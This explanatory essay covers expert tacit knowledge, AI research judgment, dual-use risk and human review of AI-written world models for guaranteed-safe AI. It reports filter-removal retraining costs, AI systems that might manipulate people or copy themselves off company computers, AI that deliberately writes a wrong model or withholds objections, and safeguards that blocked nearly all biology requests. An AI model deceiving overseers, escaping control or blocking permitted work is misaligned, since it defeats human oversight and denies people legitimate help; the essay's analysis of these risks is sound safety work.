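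A modeller who relied on the Western measurements would have used a precise, repeatable figure that was several times too low. The useful expert knowledge was that mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower Q, so the highest honestly reported reading is the most informative. An expert could write that down in one sentence, and a modeller could use it without knowing how to grease a thread.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

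Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on by personal contact. The last column of the table lists a possible counterpart for each in modelling.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | In the sapphire work | In modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal lacks space | The weaker vacuum that sufficed for trial runs | Which versions of a model failed |
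| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't think to ask | The short thread | That ACAS X strengthens its mild advice later |
| Ostensive | Showing conveys it better than words | How carefully to adjust the clamp | What an untrustworthy set of readings looks like |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | Some aspects of greasing | A habit of ignoring a sensor's first readings |
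| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | None, since both groups shared the same scientific background | Reading a graph as other scientists would |

He later divided tacit knowledge more broadly, into three kinds. People could explain relational tacit knowledge but for various reasons don't. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community.

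Modelling needs little bodily skill, so its tacit knowledge may be easier to pass on than the laser and sapphire studies suggest. Collins argues that theory also rests on unwritten rules, such as those for deciding when two uses of the symbol *x* mean the same thing. But he studied experimenters, because their skills are easier to see, and did not test the claim on theorists.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

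An experienced modeller may feel that a result is wrong before being able to explain why. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether such feelings are reliable, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. They also found that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions can feel just as convincing as right ones.

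Fire commanders and chess masters meet both conditions, but stockbrokers and political forecasters generally don't. Many professionals are expert at only part of their job. Auditors, for example, are good at checking accounts but may be much worse at spotting fraud. By the same standard, an engineer who runs a power grid every day probably has good intuitions about ordinary demand, but may have no reliable intuitions about a failure that happens once in 50 years, which is the kind of event a safety proof often depends on.

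Experts can sometimes recover the cues behind an intuition. Nurses in a unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and drew out a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed these signs with nurses from a second hospital and based a training course on the findings.

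Even a crude formula based on an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts.

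### Scoring experts with Cooke's method

When a model needs a number that nobody has measured, modellers can ask several experts and give more weight to those who judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke's method tests the experts on questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true value should have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about 1 true value should fall below the low value, 9 between the low and middle values, 9 between the middle and high values, and 1 above the high value.

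If *s* is the share of true values in each range and *p* is the expected share, the mismatch over N questions is

D = 2N × (sum of s ln(s/p) over the four ranges).

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has D = 1.8 and scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has D = 20.4 and scores 0.00014. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Even if the overconfident expert scored three times as high for narrowness, their weight would be less than a thousandth of the other expert's.

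In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness. However, equal weighting was better calibrated, which may matter more than narrowness for a safety bound.

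The method also requires someone to choose the questions first. For example, it can improve an estimate of how much water a pipe delivers, but an expert who knows that the water main is cracked gets no credit for knowing it unless someone asks about the main.

### What AI has absorbed

Language models learn from text and code, which leave out much of what experts say to one another. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that this is a serious gap. Physicists ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves largely because of tacit knowledge from conversations within closed groups of experts. Marginal Revolution's *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?* (2023) observes that scientists stop taking some papers and methods seriously without anyone publishing a refutation. A modeller unaware of this might fit an equation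 to data that specialists dismissed long ago.

AI does learn some of these verdicts once they are settled. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 largely agreed with specialists on six questions about gravitational waves. Versions the researchers had steered towards ten fringe papers repeated the fringe views just as fluently. The test covered well-established physics, so it doesn't show what an AI would do while experts were still undecided.

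AI can also learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict which of two research ideas will work better in tests. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance, at about 50 per cent. After training on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it was right 77 per cent of the time on ideas newer than its original training data. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45 to 54 per cent. The published record therefore contained useful knowledge about which ideas work, but the weaker model learned much less from it.

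On a harder set of 45 pairs, 25 specialists voted in groups of five and were right on 22, while a system built around the trained GPT-4.1 was right on 29. Forty-five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the specialists were right on fewer than half, so they clearly had no reliable intuition that the system lacked.

### Comparing research judgment

Predicting a laboratory result is closer to scientific modelling. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, and specialists about 20 per cent. But the specialists knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 80 per cent of the time when they thought a result very predictable, and 5 per cent when they thought it impossible to predict without the experiment.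 The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, however predictable they rated the result.

Knowing which predictions are unreliable may matter more for a world model than a few points of accuracy, because the modeller can replace those predictions with bounds. The newest systems in the test, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind today's best, so the gap may have narrowed.

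*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well newer models design experiments. It set eight problems in AI research, allowed 40 hours on one chip for each attempt, and had the same AI write the code for everyone. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The slightly older Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the expert, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, only 0.07 times.

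Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a system three months behind the best would be about half as efficient. This supports the view that research judgment is, for now, a frontier skill. The same trend suggests that systems behind the frontier will soon match these experts.

The problems came with a quick and accurate score for each attempt, which modellers of the physical world rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also found that the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and then disregarded any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

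Statistics textbooks recommend repeating runs, so Fable presumably knew the rule but didn't apply it. Similarly, Sehwag and colleagues found that most models predicted better when the question restated background facts the models already knew. In such cases the AI fails to use written knowledge it already has, and a checklist might help.

There is less evidence about choosing which projects to pursue, a skill that TasteVal leaves out. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers and ranked them. A separate program attempted every experiment, and three AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but the study did not show that they did better than the first experiment each model had written down.

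### Whether asking is enough

Those who think modelling will keep needing experts, or a very capable AI, can point out that nobody can ask experts for knowledge the experts don't know they have. Collins argues that new experiments always pass through a stage when even the people who can do them don't fully understand them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some knowledge can't be written down, however much space and time people have.

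The opposing view is that experts can put most of their tacit knowledge into words when asked a good question. The nurses' interviews support this view, and so does the later history of the laser. By the time Collins published his study, one article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. Even then, an American laboratory that set out to follow the article first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. The designers of ACAS X likewise explained its mild early advice once they saw what the proof had assumed.

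Polanyi thought that even recognizing a good problem takes tacit knowledge of what would solve it. Chuma and colleagues describe Herbert Simon's more general reply, that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidates and a test for solutions. Unlike proofs, world models have no such test.

For established engineering, the second view seems mostly right. A world model needs the expert's conclusions, such as which way a measurement errs, and seldom needs the skill behind them. An AI can also easily ask an expert thousands of questions, which makes it more likely to uncover something the expert never thought to mention. But the nurses had cues to reveal because they had seen many sick babies and later learned which ones were infected. Nobody has that kind of experience yet with a new virus or a new kind of machine, so there is no expert to ask.

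## Whether good modelling requires knowledge that can also do harm

An AI that knew everything virologists know could write better models of epidemics, but it could also be more help to someone who wanted to start one. An AI trained only on mathematics can search for proofs without raising this problem, but one that models biology, infrastructure or people has to know how they work, and usually also how they fail.

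It is hard to prove a system safe without learning how it can fail. To prove that a power grid stays up, a modeller has to include the combinations of faults that could bring it down. When a proof fails, a verifier can often supply a counterexample, which for the water tank might be the inflow doubling just after a reading of 85 litres. The counterexample an engineer would use to fix the tank could also show a saboteur how to flood the building.

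In biology, useful and harmful work can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Ammann's proposal for checking whether a virus can enter human cells has a similar problem, because a database of the sequences that failed the check would also be a list of dangerous ones.

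If nobody can separate the useful knowledge from the harmful, an AI good enough to model these fields could help an attacker before any guarantee covered it. To test how far the two can be separated, researchers have removed dangerous subjects from language models' training text.

### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data. On questions about the removed subjects, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, but someone modelling an epidemic needs to know biology.

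Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from what a model learns and keep the rest of biology. They hid individual words and phrases in the training data instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. The filter was therefore fairly precise, but the medicine it removed included infectious disease, so the filtered model would be a poor choice for modelling an epidemic.

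Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found little sign that more capable AI models can work out a missing subject from related ones, at least among models that learn from proteins instead of text. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. When the researchers removed only some families of virus, predictions worsened mainly for those families. Larger models generally predict the effects of mutations better, but for viral proteins the filtered models gained only about a third as much from extra size as the unfiltered ones (95 per cent interval 13 to 60 per cent). This makes filtering more useful as a safeguard, and it also suggests that general ability is a weak substitute for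 data on the system being modelled.

Anyone with a copy of a filtered model can teach it the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest protein model's lost performance with less than $80 of computing. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* were harder to retrain than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo the older suppression methods. Maiwald and colleagues still estimate that reversing the filter would take under $100 of computing, if suitable text is available. Collecting that text may be the larger obstacle, since the dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

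In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made retraining harder by pushing a model away from medical knowledge throughout its original training. The model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as it would have after filtering alone. At 20 times the cost, $100 of retraining would become only $2,000, but the experiments used different models and subjects, so the cost may not scale this way.

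These attacks require the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A company that keeps the weights secret can prevent customers from retraining the model, so it can leave the knowledge in and control who uses the model.

### The same model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released in November are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

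The safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 included smaller AI systems that detected risky requests and passed them to a less capable model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. After an update in August, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests were passed on, but Fable still didn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that these limits left it unusable for professional biology research. A scientist would have needed special access to model a new virus, but the restrictions would hardly have affected an engineer modelling a train.

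Restricting access could work for building world models, because only a small team needs to question the AI. But one of the main advantages of a formal world model is that outsiders can audit its assumptions, and a team that kept a model secret because it described how to bring down a grid would lose much of that scrutiny. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that cryptography could let outsiders confirm a proved property without seeing sensitive information. That would help them trust the proof, but they still couldn't look for missing mechanisms without reading the model.

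Mythos also shows that good modelling and misuse can depend on the same ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report in this series of tests has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. An AI without these faults would probably write better world models, but it would also be more useful to an attacker.

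### Whether laboratory skill still limits misuse

A person can know how a virus works without being able to handle one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted biological tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from language models. The models didn't increase how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either group completed it that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and those with AI did tend to get further. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The laser builders Collins studied had the same difficulty with written instructions.

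The trial's result gives some reason to think that an AI could know enough to help with modelling without making a novice dangerous, since modelling needs little manual skill. But the language models in the trial are more than a year old. By August 2026, Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 without safeguards could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Its announcement also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have biological or chemical weapons programmes, and such states can employ people who already have laboratory skills.

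Attacks on computers don't face this obstacle, because the AI can carry out the work itself, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's tests.

### Narrow modellers and vetted facts

Developers could instead give each modelling team an AI that knows only that team's field. Training many separate models would be expensive, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built one model with a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. When the model trained on virology papers, the virology module learned from all of them, but the shared part of the model learned from only about half. Switching the module off then removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

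The model, with different modules switched on, performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training as the five combined. Its resistance to retraining is less certain, because the researchers tried to restore the lost knowledge with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

A team modelling a power grid could use such a system with virology switched off, but a team modelling an epidemic would need the virology module. Switching off modules therefore limits how many dangerous subjects an AI can draw on, but doesn't make the remaining ones safe. None of these experiments tested how well the restricted models write world models.

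Another option is to leave dangerous facts out of the AI and supply them when an approved user needs them. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can supply the passage too. The researchers point out that a company could use it as an advantage by giving only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge.

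In SciLaws-Bench, language models that remembered a published formula were hardly any better at discovering what was missing from it. An AI that looked up the formula in a vetted library might therefore do almost as well as one that remembered it. But all those language models had been trained on a broad range of science. The passages in *Deep Ignorance* also always contained the answer, whereas a modeller has to know which facts to look up.

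### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous aims

An AI's knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as viruses, doesn't determine whether it is honest or has bad aims. Filtering training data seems to affect only what an AI knows. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge. An AI trained on filtered data could therefore still write a deliberately wrong world model.

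In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to have knowledge without aims. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would not act in the world or try to please anyone. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, so that people could block the action if the chance was too high. Ammann mentions a similar method for extracting hypotheses from the scientific literature to use in world models.

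If Scientist AI worked, it would remove one reason to distrust an AI modeller, the risk that it misleads people to serve its own ends. It would not stop people from asking harmful questions. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. In 2016, before Bengio's proposal, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete AI that only answers questions, partly because agents can choose what data to learn from. Scientist AI could recommend experiments for people to run, but that would be slower. Its probabilities could also be misleading if the true theory was not among those it considered, which is a problem for any weighting of rival models.

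### The AI that the approach is meant for

Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to systems that can significantly help people cause large-scale harm but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Such an AI might manipulate people, copy itself out of a company's computers or improve itself without help. Ammann proposes to contain it rather than change its goals. The upper limit on capability makes sense because an AI that found new physics could act through effects that no world model included.

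These limits apply to the AI that people want to contain, while the AI that helps write the world model is supposed to be less dangerous. That separation is already difficult in biology. By Anthropic's assessment, Fable 5 without safeguards had reached the lower end of the range, and the model that took over its risky requests was safer partly because it was less capable in biology. Approved scientists can still use the stronger model, as Mythos users do, and read what it writes before relying on it. An AI that would be dangerous if misused can therefore be a reasonable assistant for these scientists, provided that it isn't trying to deceive them.

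The problem mostly doesn't arise in some fields. The formulas for stopping a train or keeping a safe distance between cars would give an attacker little that isn't already in a textbook. In software, a model that exposes a bug helps whoever reads it first. Ammann argues that proofs can eventually favour the defender, because an attacker gains little from understanding a program with no exploitable bugs. That holds only if the model of the hardware is right, as Rowhammer showed. A designer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the world model, as Omohundro's rule for DNA synthesis machines does.

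The problem is hardest to avoid with persuasion. A model good enough to prove that an AI couldn't talk someone into a disastrous act would have to describe what persuades people, and an AI that could write such a model would know how to manipulate them.

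## Dividing the work between scientists and AI

Under the usual proposal, people choose a world model's contents and assumptions, while AI writes the model in a formal language, fits its parameters and searches for counterexamples. Ammann opposes fully automating this work because the model would then inherit the AI's mistakes, and possibly its deceptions.

Ammann's plan for ARIA's programme includes tools for authoring, elicitation and auditing. The authoring tools would let people and AI write a model together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal code. The elicitation tools would help people state their goals and assumptions, including knowledge they have never written down. The auditing tools would show people edge cases and hidden assumptions so they can judge whether to rely on the model.

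### One delivery problem, step by step

The start-up HASH leads this part of the programme. ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026) presents several of its example models, including one of liquid nitrogen deliveries. A customer's tank loses 0.96 units an hour, of which the customer uses 0.80 and the rest boils off. When the level falls to 16 units, the customer orders a tanker, which takes about 6 hours to arrive. Suppose the supplier wants an AI to schedule deliveries, and a proof that the tank never runs dry. People and machines could share the work like this:

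| Step | What people decide | What AI or other software does | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What must never happen, and which costs matter | Looks for absurd schedules that satisfy the wording | A schedule passes that nobody would want |
| Contents | Which customers, tankers and breakdowns to include | Suggests omissions | A dispatcher notices a gap, or the tank runs dry |
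| Formal writing | Whether the model matches what they meant | Writes the model and translates it back into plain terms | The translation differs from the original |
| Fitting | Which records represent future conditions | Estimates journey times and rates of use | Simulated deliveries look wrong to a driver |
| Counterexamples | Whether each one could really happen | Searches for ways the tank could run dry | People can dismiss a false alarm, but a missed case stays hidden |
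| Operation | When to stop relying on the model | Compares readings with the model | Readings disagree with it, perhaps too late |

Dei Vilkinsons of HASH divides the specification into what the AI should optimize and what it must never do. His example in the ARIA SgAI Notebook is a delayed vaccine shipment that is getting too warm. The AI may weigh cost against delay when it chooses a new route, but it must never deliver a batch that still needs a quality check.

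Deciding what to include in a model depends most on people who know the business. For example, a nitrogen model with one customer misses a delay that appears in HASH's fuller model, where the same tanker also serves a second customer 9 hours away. With one customer, ordering at 16 units is enough, because they last nearly 17 hours and the tanker needs about 6. But if the tanker has just set off for the second customer, it needs 9 hours to get there, about 4 to return and 6 more to reach the first customer. The first customer's tank runs out before those 19 hours are up. Ordering at 19 units would cover the wait. No check within the one-customer model could reveal the problem, but a dispatcher would know that the customers share a tanker.

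Fitting involves a similar choice. An early version of HASH's model draws journey times from an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the average. With an average of 6 hours, 8 per cent of simulated tankers arrive within half an hour and 6 per cent take more than 17 hours. A program could estimate the average perfectly and still produce these journeys, which a driver would recognize as unrealistic. HASH later switched to a lognormal distribution, which makes very short journeys much rarer. Neither distribution has a maximum journey time, so proving that the tank never runs dry would also require someone to set one and justify it.

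HASH writes these models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might represent a tanker, and a place "returning to the depot". If the model counts gas in whole units and the number of possible states is finite, a computer can examine them all. It could prove, for example, that the tank is never empty without an order on its way. This method doesn't apply directly when the gas level varies continuously, as it does in HASH's most realistic version. That version also includes random events, and HASH describes extending formal guarantees to such models as an open research problem. People can build and simulate a detailed model with these tools, but they can't yet count on getting the proof that guaranteed safe AI requires.

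### What the tools have achieved

In CatColab, another modelling environment, users choose a formal language suited to their subject and then build a model in it. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the software keeps the model apart from its outputs, such as simulations, so readers can inspect the assumptions separately.

*Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (Hosgood, 2026) describes an exercise that led to a new feature in CatColab. Hosgood, who is not a biologist, tried to redraw a published model of the immune response to a respiratory virus as a precise diagram that experts could correct.

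The part of the model that Hosgood redrew has six equations. Three of their terms depend only on the number of infected cells, I. The cells produce virus at the rate pI, produce interferon (a protein that helps fight the infection) at the rate qI, and die at the rate δI. Hosgood could draw these as three separate processes, or as one process in which a cell dies and releases both substances. Both drawings give the same equations, and he could not tell from the paper's list of parameters which was right, so he guessed that the processes were separate.

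The guess would matter if someone used the model to predict the effect of a drug. Suppose infected cells live for 2 days on average and produce 100 virus particles a day, or 200 in total. A drug then doubles their lifespan. Each cell now makes 400 particles if it produces virus steadily until it dies, but still only 200 if it releases a fixed number at death. Both assumptions give the same equations for untreated patients, so fitting the equations to data from those patients can't show which assumption is right. An AI that translated the equations into a formal model might choose one arbitrarily, without any biologist noticing.

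Hosgood also made many clerical errors. He connected the wrong boxes, missed terms, and created a box for "inteferon" beside the one for interferon. He found errors by turning the diagram back into equations, but he often made mistakes in that step too. Some errors remain in the published post, where two of the three alternative diagrams swap p and q, and the equations for infection have their signs reversed. Software can reliably convert diagrams into equations, which is a good reason to automate that step, but a biologist is still needed to choose between one process and three.

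AI can take on more of the work when it can test its model with little effort or risk. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites WorldCoder as early evidence that AI can help with modelling. In WorldCoder, a language model explores a simple simulated world, writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action, and revises the program when a prediction fails. The AI can try things freely in a simulated world, but a supplier can't let a customer's tank run dry to test a model.

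ARIA also funded HASH to study pharmaceutical supply chains. HASH/ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports that HASH conducted more than 100 interviews during 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. Much of what a model would need, such as when planners could bend a rule, was only in experts' heads. Planners also routinely made manual corrections for things their software didn't take into account, such as expected tariffs.

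HASH worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn supply-chain processes into mathematical models, and generated artificial data to test them. It planned pilots with companies for 2026. The interviews are good evidence that experts can supply missing knowledge when asked, though HASH sells software for this purpose, so it has an interest in the finding. The report includes no results on how well the models predict a real supply chain.

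### Whether people can check what AI writes

People may approve a world model they can't assess. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, those participants were more likely to miss it than participants who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. This tendency to rely too much on a machine is called automation bias. Reviewing a world model is a different task, but may be harder in one respect, because the reviewer has no instrument that shows the right answer.

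HASH's interviews also revealed the opposite problem. When professionals couldn't see the reasoning behind an AI's recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand, even if the AI had a low error rate. The AI then added to their work. Showing the assumptions should help with both problems, but only if people read them carefully.

The supply-chain report shows how easily an error in a specification can escape notice. It lists two safety requirements for a system that plans factory capacity. The first is to avoid a significant shortfall, and the second is that "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". The second was evidently meant to forbid wasteful investment, but as written, it requires such investment. A human reader understands the intent and may not notice the mistake, whereas a verifier would enforce a literal translation. An AI could expose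 the error by showing that a plan passes only if it builds unnecessary factories.

AI can also influence people's choices through the options it shows them. A biologist who saw only the diagram with three separate processes might accept it without thinking of the alternative. To reduce this risk, experts could write down the main causes and their doubts before they see the AI's draft. The AI could also explain the model back to the experts, as Hosgood did, so that they can say what sounds wrong. Neither precaution reveals a mechanism that both the experts and the AI have overlooked.

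Even good reviewers may not have time to read everything. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team direct and audit a much larger group of AI agents by drawing the team's attention to the decisions that need a person.

A world model reduces how often people have to review the AI's work. A controller that acts once a minute makes more than half a million decisions a year, too many for people to approve individually. People could instead review the one model used to make all those decisions. They would have to review it again whenever it changed, so weekly changes would remove much of the benefit.

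AI may also give experts more time to review a model's assumptions if it does more of the data management, calibration and sensitivity testing. *Using AI Agents with Vensim and Ventity*, the abstract for a workshop on two modelling programs, notes that building the model is usually a modest part of a project and that these other tasks can take as long.

### Whether a weaker AI is enough

ARIA originally planned for frontier AI to help people build the "gatekeeper", the system that would keep an AI within agreed limits (*Safeguarded AI V1.2*, 2024). Ammann suggests using narrow systems to assist experts instead. This would require less of the AI, but experts would have to find whatever those systems miss.

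Experts sometimes miss facts that are easy to look up. In its model of a truck fleet, HASH assumes that EU law allows 9 hours of continuous driving. The law allows 9 hours of driving in a normal day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The model's 420-kilometre motorway route takes five and a quarter hours at 80 kilometres an hour, so the driver needs a break that HASH's description of the model doesn't include. An AI well behind the frontier could find this error by comparing the model with the regulation.

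Other errors take more reasoning to find. In HASH's model of a chip factory, workers can't split a contaminated batch and rework part of it. HASH argues that the model can still compare maintenance policies, because the simplification applies to all of them. But the simplification may affect some policies more than others. Suppose early maintenance costs 10 in lost production and 5 in contaminated chips, while late maintenance costs 4 and 14. Early maintenance is cheaper, at 15 against 18. If splitting batches halves the losses from contamination, late maintenance becomes cheaper, at 11 against 12.5.

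Finding that objection requires no new science, but it does require questioning an argument that sounds reasonable. Stronger AI models are probably better at this, just as Opus found more software bugs than Sonnet when both used Specula. People could therefore have a weaker AI write the world model and a stronger one criticize it. They would need to trust the stronger AI less as a critic than as the author, because they could examine each objection before changing anything.

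This would still take a lot of expert time. Assessing 200 objections from the stronger AI at 15 minutes each would take an expert 50 hours, even if only five mattered. The experts would also have to look for omissions themselves, since the AI could miss a serious fault or deliberately fail to report it.
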